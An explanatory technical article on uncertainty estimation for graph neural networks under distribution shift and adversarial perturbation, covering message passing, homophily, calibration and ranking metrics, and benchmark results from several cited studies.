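# Uncertainty estimation for graph neural networks under distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

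## Graph neural networks and the uncertainty of their predictions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes an output for each node of a graph from the data of that node and the nodes around it. Companies and laboratories use GNNs to flag fraudulent accounts, recommend products and predict the properties of molecules. Like most classifiers, a GNN labels every node it receives, including nodes unlike anything in its training data. Uncertainty estimation gives each label a number that indicates how far a user can rely on that label. This is harder on graphs than on images or tables because the nodes depend on one another. It is most needed when the graph has changed since training, either naturally or because someone altered it on purpose.

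### Node classification and message passing

An attributed graph consists of $n$ nodes, the edges between them, and a list of numbers (features) for every node. An adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. Row $i$ of a matrix $X$ holds the features of node $i$. In node classification, each node belongs to one of $C$ classes, and the task is to infer the classes of nodes whose labels are missing. The task is semi-supervised when only a few nodes have labels and the model also learns from the features and edges of the rest.

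The standard example is Cora, a graph of 2,708 machine-learning papers joined by 5,429 citation links. The features of a paper record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and the seven classes are research areas such as neural networks and reinforcement learning. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class, about 5% of the graph, and tested on 1,000 others. One layer of their graph convolutional network (GCN) computes

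$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ is $A$ plus the identity matrix, so each node counts as its own neighbour. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds the resulting neighbour counts, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each node receives a weighted sum of its neighbours' representations and its own. This step is called message passing, and other GNNs differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours' representations. Kipf and Welling used two layers, so each prediction depends on every paper up to two citations away.

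The last layer yields $C$ scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$ per node, and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}.$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence.

For example, a graph might have three papers, with paper 2 linked to papers 1 and 3, and two classes, neural networks and reinforcement learning. Each paper starts with a score for each class, computed from its own words. One averaging step then replaces each score with the unweighted mean of that class's scores over the paper and its neighbours.

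| Paper | Own scores | Own probability of "neural networks" | Scores after averaging | Probability after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 95% | (1.5, 1.5) | 50% |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 5% | (2, 1) | 73% |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 95% | (1.5, 1.5) | 50% |

The predicted class of paper 2 changes, and the predictions for papers 1 and 3 lose all their confidence. With the GCN's own weights, which are smaller for neighbours that have more links, the figures are 81% for paper 2 and 57% for the other two.

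The 50% probability for paper 1 shows a weakness of the softmax as a measure of uncertainty. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so (1.5, 1.5), strong evidence for both classes, gives the same result as (0, 0), no evidence for either. They also always sum to one, so the model still assigns a paper from a research area missing from the training labels to one of the known classes, sometimes with high confidence. In *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) report that GNNs tend to be underconfident on familiar data, but that their scores can grow without limit far from the training data, and confidence grows with them.

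### Homophily and the two settings

Averaging over neighbours helps when the neighbours are of the same class. Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, and heterophily is the opposite. Citation graphs are mostly homophilous, since papers cite work in their own area. Fraudsters, by contrast, rarely connect to other fraudsters. The simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) examines it along with several other measures. Comparing edge homophily across datasets can mislead. If every node has exactly one neighbour in each class, the edges carry no information about class, yet edge homophily is 0.5 with two classes and 0.14 with seven.

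Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analysed an artificial graph that shows how much homophily matters. Each node has a single feature, centred at $+r$ for one class and $-r$ for the other, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and averages the features of its $d$ neighbours. If each neighbour of a positive-class node shares its class with probability $h$, the average has mean $r(2h-1)$ and variance $\frac{1}{d}\left[\sigma^2+4r^2h(1-h)\right]$, where the first term comes from noise in the features and the second from the mix of classes among the neighbours. When $r=\sigma=1$, classifying a node by its own feature alone is correct about 84% of the time. With ten neighbours, averaging raises this to about 98% at $h=0.9$, because the noise cancels, but lowers it to about 67% at $h=0.6$. Below $h=0.5$ the average tends towards the wrong class,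 and more neighbours make an error more likely unless the model has learned to reverse the sign.

Kipf and Welling used only 140 labels from Cora, but they used the feature vectors and links of all the papers, including the test papers. In this transductive setting, the training graph contains the test nodes without their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive after training, as new nodes or as a whole new graph. The choice of setting affects what a test of uncertainty measures, because an unusual node in a transductive graph has already taken part in message passing during training and may have influenced the weights of the model that should now detect it.

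### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. For example, the citation graph Cora classifies "The Neural Network House: An overview", a paper about controlling a home's energy use, as reinforcement learning. In a test reported in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023), a language model classified it as neural networks, and the text supports either answer. The larger citation graph ogbn-arxiv has the same ambiguity because many of its papers have several subject labels at their source and the dataset keeps only one. A good model should split its probability between the classes that fit such a paper, however many other papers it was trained on.

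Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. In *Graph Posterior Network*, Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) ranked the papers of CoraML, a variant of Cora, by an epistemic score that their model, GPN, computes from each paper's words alone. Among the most uncertain were entries whose abstract consisted of a line such as "Internal Report 97-01". When the score also took account of links, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers had no chain of citations joining them to the largest connected part of the graph. Labels for a few papers in those isolated groups would be informative.

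This difference is useful when more nodes can be labelled. *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger et al., 2024) compares a node that is uncertain because it has a link into the other class with a node that is uncertain because no labelled node lies near it. The paper proves that, for an ideal classifier that knows how the graph was generated, labelling the node with the highest epistemic uncertainty brings the largest relative gain in confidence in the correct labels of the remaining nodes. On five citation and co-purchase graphs, however, no existing estimator reliably beat choosing nodes at random. The paper's own approximation of the ideal estimate did better than the others, which suggests that the existing estimators were at fault, rather than the idea of labelling the node with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

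Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* that a larger graph need not be more informative about the process that produced a smaller one. A larger sample of independent examples always holds more information about the same source, but the nodes of a graph depend on one another. They therefore require that a small graph have exactly the same distribution as a piece cut from a larger graph. Some well-known random graph models, including many models of sparse graphs, fail this condition. Stadler and colleagues count conflict between neighbours as aleatoric uncertainty, while some later methods let it raise epistemic uncertainty.

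### Why methods for independent inputs do not carry over

Most uncertainty methods for neural networks assume that inputs are independent of one another. For images, a common approach is to measure how far a new image lies from the training images. It is unclear how to define this distance for a node in a graph. In a citation graph, for example, a paper's text can be ordinary while its position in the graph is unusual, or the reverse. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann distinguish between uncertainty that arises at a single node, in its neighbourhood, and across a whole cluster. A method that looks for disagreement between neighbours will detect a single out-of-place paper, but it can miss a cluster of papers from an unknown field, because these resemble one another.

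The three-paper example shows how an error in one paper's data affects the predictions for the papers linked to it. Suppose all three papers are about neural networks and began with scores (3, 0), so that the model predicted the right class for each with 95% confidence. Then an error in the data changes the scores of paper 2 to (0, 3). Without links, the model would now misclassify paper 2 with 95% confidence. With links, its neighbours' scores correct the prediction, and the model gives the right class 73%. However, the model's confidence for papers 1 and 3 drops from 95% to 50%, although their own data has not changed.

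A larger error removes the benefit of averaging. If paper 2 has scores (0, 30), averaging gives it (2, 10) and its neighbours (1.5, 15), and all three predictions are wrong with more than 99.9% confidence. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) point out in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* that one outlying neighbour can move a sum or a mean arbitrarily far. They replaced the mean with a weighted average that gives little weight to neighbours far from the others, and proved that its error stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the inputs are corrupt.

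Stadler and colleagues measured the effect on CoraML by replacing the features of some nodes with random noise. With 20% of the nodes corrupted, the accuracy of the other models in their comparison fell by more than 50%, and those models became more certain as they became less accurate. A small share of corrupted nodes can do this much damage because each layer combines a node with its neighbours. A paper in Cora has four links on average, so by a rough calculation, if 20% of papers are corrupted at random, a single layer brings noise into $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, of the papers with four links. GPN lost less than 5% of its accuracy even with 80% of the nodes corrupted, because it gives nodes with unfamiliar features almost no weight when it combines neighbours.

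Unlike an independent input, a node with nonsense features can still be labelled correctly because of its neighbours, so one user may want an alarm and another may not. Stadler and colleagues therefore report two scores, one from the node's own features and one that also includes its neighbours. In their experiments, the score from features alone detected nodes with extreme noise almost perfectly, while the score that included neighbours was little better than guessing.

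### Natural shift, random corruption and chosen attacks

In *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) separate noise, distribution shift and adversarial attack, three threats that studies of reliability often group together.

A natural shift is a difference between training and use that nobody designed. Ogbn-arxiv reproduces one by splitting its papers by publication date, so that the test papers are newer and have fewer citations. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples. People tend to label the most visited web pages or most influential users first, and a program that collects data by following links covers only one region of the graph. Operators also train models on one graph and run them on another. Bazhenov and colleagues say that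 in all these cases a model should either stay accurate or show the problem in its uncertainty estimates. This is hard when homophily falls from 0.9 to 0.6, as in Bahi's graph, because accuracy can drop everywhere without any single node looking unusual.

Random corruption consists of errors that do not depend on the model, such as faulty measurements or invented details in a user profile. Li and colleagues treat noise as the main source of aleatoric uncertainty, and shift and attack as sources of epistemic uncertainty, because suitable extra training data could reduce it. This division fits noise already in the training data, but most experiments add noise after training, which makes the corruption a kind of distribution shift as well. A useful uncertainty estimate should rise at corrupted nodes whose neighbours cannot compensate for the errors, and at uncorrupted nodes that the errors affect.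 When Stadler and colleagues changed edges at random, the aleatoric uncertainty of every model in their comparison rose.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to harm the prediction. This choice makes a large difference even when the amount of change is the same. Suppose there are seven classes, and a node and its four neighbours each have a score of 3 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Averaging gives 77% confidence in the correct label. If six false links are added, one to a node from each of the other classes, the true class still wins with 33%. If an attacker directs all six to nodes of a single wrong class, that class wins with 37%, slightly more confidence than the correct prediction had under random corruption. Random errors tend to scatter, which lowers confidence, whereas an attacker can make the errors agree. Uncertainty should therefore be higher at attacked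 nodes than at clean ones, but success against random noise is poor evidence that a method achieves this, and an attacker may also target the uncertainty score itself.

Researchers broadly agree that uncertainty should be high under a severe shift, but not on what it should be under a mild one. Stadler and colleagues note two defensible aims for the mild case. A model can be robust and carry on as before because the change is slight, or it can detect the change and raise an alarm. The mathematical guarantees for GPN cover only extreme features, so they don't settle the mild case. The two aims can also conflict inside a model. Bazhenov and colleagues found evidence of a trade-off between how well a model's representations support classification under a structural shift and how well they separate shifted nodes from familiar ones. For example, a representation that ignores the difference between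 old and new papers lets the model classify both in the same way, but gives it little information to tell them apart.

Much of the dispute is about what the uncertainty score is for. Flagging a shifted node that the model classifies correctly helps in deciding when to retrain but not in catching misclassified nodes. Stadler and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was better for detecting shifted nodes and aleatoric uncertainty was better for detecting misclassified ones. Meneghini and colleagues add that detecting shifted nodes is a different goal from measuring epistemic uncertainty. In their tests on the citation graph PubMed, the aleatoric scores of several models detected shifted nodes better than the epistemic scores did.

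## How shifted graphs are built and how uncertainty is scored

To test an uncertainty estimate, researchers need a graph that differs from the training data in a known way and a measure of how good the estimate is on that graph. The choice of graph and the choice of measure both affect which method looks best. Some measures assess the predicted probabilities, while others assess only how the estimate ranks the nodes.

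### Scoring the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

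where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Suppose a model labels 60 nodes with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, and labels another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 10 and 15 points, and the ECE is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.15=0.12$.

With one bin for all 100 nodes, the mean confidence and the accuracy would both be 78% and the ECE would be zero, because the overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out. The same can happen when a test set mixes ID and OOD nodes, since GNNs tend to be underconfident on familiar data and overconfident far from it. The ECE can then be low even though the model is badly calibrated on both. An uninformative model can also have a low ECE. If two classes are equally common, a model that gives each class a 50%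 probability for every node has an ECE of zero.

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoid this problem because they compare each node's probabilities with its own label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(p_{ic}-y_{ic})^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{i,t_i}.$$

Here $p_{ic}$ is the probability of class $c$ for node $i$, $t_i$ is the node's true class, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if $c=t_i$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and on average both scores are lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. If 70% of the papers with a given text and set of links belong to class A and the rest to class B, the expected Brier score is 0.42 for a model that assigns A a probability of 70%, 0.50 for one that assigns it 50%, and 0.60 for one that assigns it 100%.

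The Brier score and the NLL differ most on confident errors. If a model gives a node's true class 0.1% and one wrong class the rest, that node adds about 2 to the Brier sum, which is the most any node can add, and 6.9 to the NLL sum, where there is no upper limit. A few confidently wrong nodes can therefore dominate the NLL. Brier scores from different papers may also be on different scales. Stadler and colleagues, for example, print a formula that divides by the number of classes instead of the number of nodes and does not square the distance.

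### Scoring the ranking

To test OOD detection, researchers measure how well an uncertainty score separates OOD nodes from ID nodes. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD node has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID node. With $u_i$ for the uncertainty of node $i$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{ID}}\,n_{\text{OOD}}}\sum_{i\in\text{ID}}\ \sum_{j\in\text{OOD}}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[u_j>u_i]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[u_j=u_i]\Bigr),$$

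where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three ID nodes have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three OOD nodes have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The OOD node has the higher uncertainty in eight of the nine ID-OOD pairs, all except the pair with 0.4 and 0.3, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

Halving all six scores does not change their order, so the AUROC stays at 89%, but calibration does change. Suppose each score is one minus the model's confidence, and the model labels four of the six nodes correctly. Its accuracy is 67% and its mean confidence is 65%, so with a single bin the ECE is 0.02. Halving the scores raises the mean confidence to 82.5% and the ECE to 0.16. It also affects a user who sends every node with an uncertainty above 0.25 to a human reviewer. This rule catches all three OOD nodes and raises one false alarm before the halving,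 but catches only one OOD node afterwards.

Misclassification detection uses the same formula, with misclassified nodes in place of OOD nodes and correctly classified nodes in place of ID nodes. If the two misclassified nodes among the six have scores of 0.3 and 0.4, each scores higher than two of the four correct nodes and lower than the other two. The AUROC is then 50%, no better than guessing, although the same scores give 89% for OOD detection. Accuracy also matters when comparing models on this measure, because each model is tested on its own errors, and a more accurate model may make only errors that are hard to detect.

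An AUROC far below 50% means that the score separates nodes in the wrong direction. When Stadler and colleagues replaced node features in CoraML with Gaussian noise, an epistemic score computed from the raw outputs of a GCN had an AUROC of 0.3%, so almost every noisy node looked more certain than the clean ones. Reversing the sign of the score would correct this result, but a user who does not know which shift to expect cannot know when to reverse it.

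Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common OOD nodes are. A random score gets 50% if half the test nodes are OOD and 80% if four fifths are, whereas its AUROC is 50% in both cases.

Papers also compute "aleatoric uncertainty" in different ways. Stadler and colleagues use the negative of the highest class probability, while Fuchsgruber and colleagues use the entropy $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$ for ordinary GNNs. These measures can rank the same two nodes differently. With three classes, a node with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more uncertain than one with (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) by the first measure, because its maximum is lower (0.5 against 0.55), but less uncertain by the second, because its entropy is lower (0.69 against 1.00).

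### Noise, left-out classes and conflicting neighbours

The simplest way to make a node OOD is to replace its features with noise. Stadler and colleagues used two kinds of noise on features that record which words occur in a paper. Bernoulli noise marks each word as present or absent with equal probability. Gaussian noise replaces each entry with a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which produces fractions and negative numbers that never occur in present-or-absent features.

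Bernoulli noise is a large shift on CoraML, although Stadler and colleagues describe it as a small perturbation because the features remain zeros and ones. The average CoraML paper contains about 50 of the 2,879 words, and replacing its features with coin tosses raises that to about 1,440. The shift is much milder on Amazon Photos, a graph of products that customers buy together, where the average product has 259 of 745 features and coin tosses produce about 373. The score that GPN computes from a node's features alone detected the noise with an AUROC of 89% on CoraML and 75% on Amazon Photos.

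Fuchsgruber and colleagues added a milder version that draws each word with its own frequency in the dataset. A paper generated this way has a plausible number of common and rare words, but no topic. They also perturbed half of all nodes at once, whereas Stadler and colleagues perturbed one node at a time, leaving its neighbours clean, and compared its uncertainty before and after. A CoraML paper has about five links, so when half of all nodes are noisy, the chance that all five neighbours are clean is $0.5^5$, or 3%. Nearly every ID node in this test therefore has a noisy neighbour, and an uncertainty estimate that rises at such a node counts as an error even if the prediction has become less reliable.

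In a left-out-class test, researchers withhold the labels of some classes during training and treat the nodes of those classes as OOD. This imitates a new type of user joining a social network. Stadler and colleagues left out three of seven classes on CoraML, which contain 45% of the nodes, and 15 of 40 classes on ogbn-arxiv, which contain 39%. The model cannot classify a left-out node correctly, so accuracy can be measured only on the remaining classes. Fuchsgruber and colleagues ran the test twice, once leaving out the last classes in the dataset's numbering and once those with the most links to other classes.

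Most of these graphs are homophilic, so left-out nodes tend to be neighbours of one another, and averaging uncertainty over neighbours helps detect them. Including neighbours in GPN's score raised its AUROC from 81% to 86% on CoraML, from 77% to 92% on Amazon Photos and from 62% to 75% on ogbn-arxiv. In the noise test, where neighbours are clean, including them reduced its AUROC on CoraML from 89% to 55%. A comparison that uses only one of these tests can therefore favour a method because of how much it averages over neighbours.

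Fuchsgruber and colleagues also built a shift from conflict between neighbours. The local homophily of a node is the share of its neighbours that belong to its own class:

$$h_i = \frac{|\{j\in N_i : y_j=y_i\}|}{|N_i|},$$

where $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$ and $y_i$ is its class. A paper with four links, three of them within its own field, has $h_i=0.75$. They trained on the half of the nodes with the highest values and treated the other half as OOD. This shift was hard to detect, and the best AUROC was 77% on CoraML and 68% on Amazon Photos. It is also a questionable test of epistemic scores for anyone who counts conflict between neighbours as aleatoric.

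### Leakage in the transductive setting

Stadler and colleagues worked in the transductive setting, removing the left-out classes from the training labels but keeping their nodes in the graph, where those nodes can influence the weights. For example, a word may occur only in papers of a left-out class. If a labelled paper cites one of these papers, message passing carries the word to the labelled paper, and training adjusts the word's weights. Without the left-out papers, the word would never reach a labelled node, and its weights would stay near their random starting values or shrink towards zero.

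This leakage can help or harm detection. If the labelled papers around the left-out class all belong to one field, the model may learn the word as a sign of that field and then label the left-out papers with high confidence. Fuchsgruber and colleagues argue that the leakage helps Dirichlet methods, which predict an amount of evidence for each node, because their training encourages low evidence for anomalous nodes. In an inductive version of the tests, they deleted the OOD nodes and their links before training and restored them afterwards, and their own energy-based method, GEBM, had the best average rank on every dataset. In the transductive version, two Dirichlet methods did better than GEBM on two datasets.

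Other results suggest that the effect of the leakage varies by graph. At detecting left-out classes on CoraML, GPN scored 86% in the transductive test of Stadler and colleagues and 88% in the inductive test of Fuchsgruber and colleagues. On Amazon Photos, it scored 92% and 87%, respectively. The two studies also differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues consider the inductive setting more realistic because OOD data is rarely available before deployment. This is true of users who join later, but less so of a web graph whose operator has collected every page and labelled only some, since the unlabelled pages of unknown types are then present from the start. Deleting nodes during training also causes a shift in the ID nodes. If a random half of the nodes is missing, the average remaining node has about half its usual number of links, and its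 neighbourhood roughly doubles in size at test time.

Information about the test can also leak through tuning. Stadler and colleagues point out that an earlier Dirichlet method used one regularisation strength for OOD detection and another for classification. They used a single value for both, because the task a deployed model will face is not known in advance.

### Dates, covariate shift and concept shift

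Splitting a graph by publication date, as ogbn-arxiv does, creates a shift without artificially altering the data. Several things change at once, including topics, vocabulary and citation counts, so the cause of a drop in accuracy can't be identified from the drop alone.

To separate the causes, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, built splits around one chosen attribute that should not determine a node's class, such as a paper's publication year or its number of links. They distinguish two kinds of shift. If $X$ is the input, including the node's features and the graph around it, and $Y$ is the class, then

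- in a covariate shift $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same;
- in a concept shift $P(Y\mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays the same.

For a covariate split, Gui and colleagues sort the nodes by the attribute and cut the list into non-overlapping training, validation and test sets. For example, the training papers may be old and the test papers new. For a concept split, every set contains all values of the attribute, but the relationship between attribute and class differs between sets. Each node enters a set with a probability that depends on both its attribute and its class. In the training set, papers from a certain year might come mostly from one field, and in the test set mostly from another. A model that has learned to predict the field from the year then makes mistakes. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that such a split inevitably changes $P(X)$ too.

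The table shows accuracy on ID and OOD test nodes for a GCN with ordinary training. Cora here is a larger version with 70 classes, and WebKB is a small graph of university web pages.

| Graph and attribute | Covariate: ID → OOD | Concept: ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, number of different words | 70.4 → 64.9 | 66.1 → 64.6 |
| Cora, number of links | 72.3 → 56.3 | 68.7 → 60.5 |
| Arxiv, publication year | 72.7 → 71.1 | 74.8 → 67.3 |
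| Arxiv, number of links | 77.5 → 58.9 | 75.3 → 63.0 |
| WebKB, university | 38.3 → 14.3 | 65.0 → 27.8 |

On Arxiv, the change in year alone lowers performance by less than 2 points, while the change in the number of links lowers it by almost 19. Gui and colleagues also tested nine training methods designed for shifts, and most performed about as well as ordinary training.

Their benchmark scores predictions, not uncertainty, but its two definitions of shift also matter for uncertainty. An uncertainty score is a function of the input, so if inputs have exactly the same distribution in training and in use, the score does too, and its AUROC for telling the two apart is 50% for every method. No method can detect a pure concept shift without new labels, even though the model's accuracy and calibration may fall sharply, so a low AUROC on this type of shift is not a fault in the estimator.

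### Splits by position in the graph

Bazhenov and colleagues object that pure covariate and concept shifts rarely occur in practice, and that GOOD relies mostly on node features and needs a suitable attribute for each dataset. Their alternative uses only the links, so it works on any graph. They compute a number $\sigma_i$ for every node, then label the half with the smallest values ID and the other half OOD. They define $\sigma_i$ in three ways, each of which produces a different shift.

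The popularity split uses PageRank, which measures how often a random walker visits each node. At each step the walker follows a random link or, with probability $\alpha$, jumps to a node drawn from a distribution $p$. The vector $\pi$ of visit frequencies satisfies

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi + \alpha p,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of link counts and $p_i=1/n$ for every node. Bazhenov and colleagues set $\sigma_i=-\pi_i$, so the model trains on popular nodes and meets unpopular ones later. The date split of ogbn-arxiv has a similar effect.

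The locality split uses personalised PageRank, in which the walker always jumps back to the same node, here the one with the highest ordinary PageRank. The ID half is a compact region around this node, like the part of the web that a crawler has reached. Plain distance from the node would work less well, because many nodes lie at the same distance and the split could not have an exact size. In the three-paper example, with paper 2 in the middle, ordinary PageRank with $\alpha=0.2$ gives papers 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26. If the walker always jumps back to paper 1, the scores are 0.38, 0.44 and 0.18, and paper 3 becomes the most remote.

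The density split uses the local clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that have a link between them:

$$c_i = \frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours and $\gamma_i$ is the number of links among them. A node with four neighbours has six pairs, and if three of the pairs are linked, $c_i=0.5$. With $\sigma_i=-c_i$, nodes in dense neighbourhoods are ID. The OOD half contains nodes with a single link and also central nodes with very many. The direction matters, because in one public benchmark graph, OGB-Products, the training nodes of the official split have lower clustering than the test nodes, the reverse of this design.

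Bazhenov and colleagues randomly split the ID half into training (30% of the graph), validation (10%) and test (10%) nodes. They split the OOD half into a validation set of the less extreme nodes (10%) and a test set of the most extreme (40%). They compared methods on seven citation, co-authorship and co-purchase graphs, and added OGB-Products, with 2.4 million nodes, to study the shifts themselves. All the graphs are homophilous.

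The table gives averages over the eight graphs for a plain GCN. The accuracy drop is relative, so a fall on CoraML from 85.8% to 82.4% counts as 3.9%. The AUROC uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the uncertainty score. The ratios are the shares of ID and OOD nodes.

| Split | Drop, 50:50 | Drop, 70:30 | Drop, 90:10 | AUROC, 50:50 | AUROC, 70:30 | AUROC, 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
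| Popularity | 4.4% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Locality | 13.6% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 86 | 79 | 73 |
| Density | 5.5% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 52 | 54 | 63 |

In the main 50:50 design, the locality split reduces accuracy most, by up to 31% on Amazon Photos. It also changes the class balance more than the other splits. Most of this accuracy loss disappears as the training region grows, because training then covers almost every part of the graph.

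A large drop in accuracy does not always come with a high AUROC. On Amazon Computers, accuracy fell by 8% under the density split, but the AUROC was 44%, so the model was slightly more certain on the nodes where it was less accurate. On CiteSeer, a citation graph, accuracy was the same on unpopular and popular nodes, yet entropy still detected the unpopular ones with an AUROC of 68%.

Bazhenov and colleagues attribute the failure on the density split to standard GNNs being unable to count triangles, which the clustering coefficient depends on. This explains an AUROC near 50% but not the 36% on OGB-Products. A possible reason for the lower score is that the OOD half includes central nodes, and averaging over many neighbours tends to raise confidence.

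### How the methods ranked, and a doubt about popularity

On the seven smaller graphs, Bazhenov and colleagues compared six uncertainty estimates. Two were the entropy of one softmax GCN and the disagreement among several softmax GCNs trained separately (a deep ensemble). The other four came from the Dirichlet methods GPN and NatPN, each as a single model and as an ensemble. NatPN does not spread evidence over links, but here it used a GCN to process the input. The table gives the average rank by AUROC, where 1 is best.

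| Method | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| GPN | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Ensemble of GPNs | 3.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| NatPN | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Ensemble of NatPNs | 5.7 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

Softmax entropy and the deep ensemble clearly beat the Dirichlet methods on popularity and locality. On density, the ensemble is only just ahead of NatPN, and entropy is behind three of the four Dirichlet methods. The ranks also don't show how much some methods vary between runs. On one co-authorship graph, NatPN's AUROC under the locality split was 60%, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

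Results were similar for methods meant to keep accuracy high under the shifts. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, and the deep ensemble ranked best on OOD accuracy. More elaborate methods that generate artificial training environments or try to make ID and OOD representations alike did worse on average.

Entropy's good result on the popularity split may be weak evidence that it estimates uncertainty well. Fuchsgruber and colleagues point out that many models have a built-in bias towards nodes with many links. In a GCN, the weights that a node gives its neighbours do not sum to one. Suppose every node has scores of 3 for the right class and 0 for the other, and a node's neighbours each have eight links. After one layer, a node with a single link has a score of 2.2 and a confidence of 90%, while a node with 15 links has a score of 3.9 and a confidence of 98%. The features are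 identical, so the difference comes only from the number of links. They conclude that a classifier's confidence should not depend on popularity, and that the test favours models with this weighting. Their own method did less well on this shift than on the others.

However, nodes with few links can be harder to classify. In Bahi's artificial graph, where 90% of a node's neighbours share its class, averaging ten neighbours gave the right class about 98% of the time, but a single neighbour gave it only 77% of the time. Lower confidence is therefore correct for the node with one neighbour, but the confidence should fall by the right amount, which AUROC cannot measure.

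The same doubt affects the trade-off that Bazhenov and colleagues found between classifying shifted nodes and detecting them. To give a node's own features more influence in the GCN, they reduced three message-passing layers to two, processed each node separately before message passing, added connections that carry a node's representation past a layer, and replaced GCN layers with GraphSAGE layers, which handle a node's own representation apart from its neighbours'. They then counted the graphs, out of seven, on which the new model was better, equal or worse.

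| Split | OOD accuracy: better / equal / worse | OOD detection: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 5 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Locality | 3 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 6 |
| Density | 5 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 3 |

On the popularity split, the new model classified unpopular nodes better on most graphs but detected them worse on all of them. On CoraML, the detection AUROC fell from 76% to 56%. The density split does not fit this pattern, since both detection and accuracy improved on four graphs. GraphSAGE layers do not weight by link count as the GCN does, so some of the lost detection on the popularity split may come from the change in weighting rather than from a trade-off in the representation. An experiment that changed only the weighting would separate the two effects. The accuracy counts are also in some doubt for one of the seven graphs, because the detailed tables list identical accuracies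 for two different co-authorship graphs under three of the methods.

### Natural shifts on industrial graphs

Almost all these tests use citation and co-purchase graphs, and most of the shifts are artificial. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) contains 14 datasets from industrial applications, such as websites, social networks, road networks, and product and review services. Seven are for node classification, including three for fraud detection. Homophily in the graphs ranges from almost none to very strong. Their features are mostly numbers and categories instead of text.

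For most datasets the benchmark has a temporal split, with the earliest 50% of nodes for training, the next 25% for validation and the latest 25% for testing. Comparing this with a random split of the same proportions shows how much of the difficulty comes from time. There is also an inductive version of the temporal split. The table gives results for a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The first three rows show accuracy, and the others show average precision, a measure for rare classes that summarises the precision-recall curve.

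| Task | Random split | Temporal, transductive | Temporal, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product category | 79.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
| Region of a social network user | 46.7 | 20.4 | 13.4 |
| Topic of a website | 50.5 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Banned crowd workers | 63.8 | 38.6 | 24.5 |
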